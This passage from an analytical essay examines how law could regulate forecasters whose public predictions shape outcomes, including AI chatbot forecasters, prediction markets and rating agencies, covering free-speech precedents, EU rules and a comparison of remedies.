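The calculation is a thought experiment, not a finding in the case, but it shows that even with a large market share, Google would have little power over a rival that got few visitors through search.

This method of estimation is hard to apply to a public forecaster because it assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. That assumption is reasonable for people searching alone but false for the choice between A and B. Suppose an investigator shows "10%" to a few readers while everyone else sees "90%". If those readers think everyone saw "10%", they take B, and the forecaster looks powerful. If they know what the others saw, they take A, and the forecaster appears to have no power. Yet changing the forecast for everyone would move 80% of the population. To measure this effect, the investigator would have to give different forecasts to whole communities,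 which is hard to arrange and perhaps unethical when the forecast concerns a bank.

Performative power is more promising as a way to decide which forecasters deserve scrutiny than as proof that one of them broke the law. Hardt and colleagues suggest using it as a flag for further investigation. A court would also have to decide whether to count forecasts that wouldn't come true, because counting them could make even an honest pollster look dangerous.

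### Forecasts as protected speech

In the United States, the First Amendment protects many forecasts from legal action. In 1993 a Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's, which published a negative view of the district's finances during the sale. Buyers withdrew, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate. The district sued Moody's, partly under antitrust law, and lost. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that Moody's view was a protected opinion that nobody could prove false. A self-consistent forecast would be even harder to attack, because it comes true.

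The protection has limits. In 2009 a federal court in New York refused to extend it to ratings that agencies had given only to a select group of investors. Antitrust law also applies to publishers. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that press freedom allowed newspapers to combine to keep competitors out of a news service. A court could probably use the same reasoning against forecasters who colluded on their forecasts or shut a rival out of shared data.

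A cap on audience share would face a much bigger obstacle. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some speakers so that others can be better heard. American law has long limited how many television stations one company can own, but courts accepted such limits largely because broadcast frequencies are scarce, and websites and chatbots don't need broadcast frequencies. Licensing forecasters, as Japan does, would also be legally risky, since a federal court in 1999 struck down a registration requirement for publishers of general advice on commodity trading.

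Other democracies allow more regulation, within limits. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a ban on publishing new polls in the last three days of a campaign. Under EU regulation, investors and borrowers can sue a rating agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence. The European Parliament and Council set that standard partly because different methods may produce different ratings, "none of which can be considered as incorrect". Someone harmed by an agency's choice between two accurate ratings would therefore have to show that the agency broke the rules in making that choice, for example by having a conflict of interest.

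### Prediction markets and AI forecasters

American law treats most prediction markets as exchanges for financial contracts. Exchanges regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. This rule protects traders from someone who rigs the price or the event. It doesn't cover cases where an unmanipulated price changes the event because the public sees it. Several states also argue that sports contracts on these exchanges are gambling and need a state licence, but that dispute has little to do with forecasting.

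The commission's staff let PredictIt operate on conditions that included a limit of $850 per trader on each contract, which legally capped one person's influence over a public forecast. The staff let PredictIt raise the limit in 2025. Nechepurenko warns that deregulation in 2025 and 2026 may attract more trading while making prices less reliable as public signals. His worry is reasonable for markets where one trader can hold a fifth of the contracts, but it is still a prediction. He also questions whether accuracy is the right test for a market once people use its price to coordinate, though current rules don't include a different test.

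Laws on AI address related problems but not forecasting authority itself. The EU's AI Act classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. A system meant only to predict the vote probably falls outside that description, even if its forecast has the same effect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and public debate. A chatbot forecaster with that many users could come under this law if it counted as a search engine. The duties would then apply because of the size of its audience, without anyone having to show that it had done anything wrong.

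The proposals aimed specifically at AI forecasters come from researchers, not legislators. Developers could voluntarily adopt Hudson's payments and Heitzig's rule for choosing a report. A legislature could make part of these designs mandatory, for example by requiring a developer with a large audience to check whether more than one forecast would come true and, if so, publish them all.

### Comparing the remedies

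| Remedy | Closest existing rule | Effect on the choice between A and B | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Court-ordered sale of part of a company | Ends one forecaster's control if no successor can tip the majority alone | The successors may publish the same forecast |
| Cap on audience share | Germany's 30% presumption for television | Same as a break-up, while the cap holds | Measuring belief; free speech |
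| Disclosure | The EU's public website for ratings | Reveals the choice but may leave the outcome unchanged | Someone still has to choose |
| Ending mandated reliance | Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act | None, since nobody has to follow the forecaster | Voluntary followers remain |

Breaking up an AI forecaster would be unusually easy to do badly. If a court split the company into five and gave each a copy of the same model, all five would publish the same forecasts. To reduce steering, the court would also have to separate their data and methods, then wait for their forecasts to diverge. That is a drastic intervention when the company may have done nothing wrong and people simply believe its forecasts.

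A cap on a forecaster's audience would have to avoid forcing readers to leave one they trust. A regulator could bar forecasters above the limit from signing exclusive distribution deals. The court did this to Google, though it had found that Google broke the law. The regulator would also need to base the limit on what audience is large enough to tip the outcome, which depends on how many people are already committed to each side.

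Disclosure is less burdensome and fits free-speech law better, particularly when a company only has to publish facts about its own service. It might not change the outcome, as the sceptic's case showed, but people could learn about the choice in time to demand that somebody accountable make it. Where rules require reliance on a forecaster, ending them also imposes little burden and leaves forecasters free to publish, but it would not affect a chatbot that millions of people consult by choice.

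Governments can also reduce steering without regulating forecasters, by changing what people stand to lose. Deposit insurance protects customers' insured savings even if others withdraw theirs, so a forecast of a bank run gives those customers little reason to join one. A legislature can also choose a technical standard itself, as the EU did when it required USB-C charging ports on phones. The law settled which plug would win, so forecasts could no longer influence the outcome.
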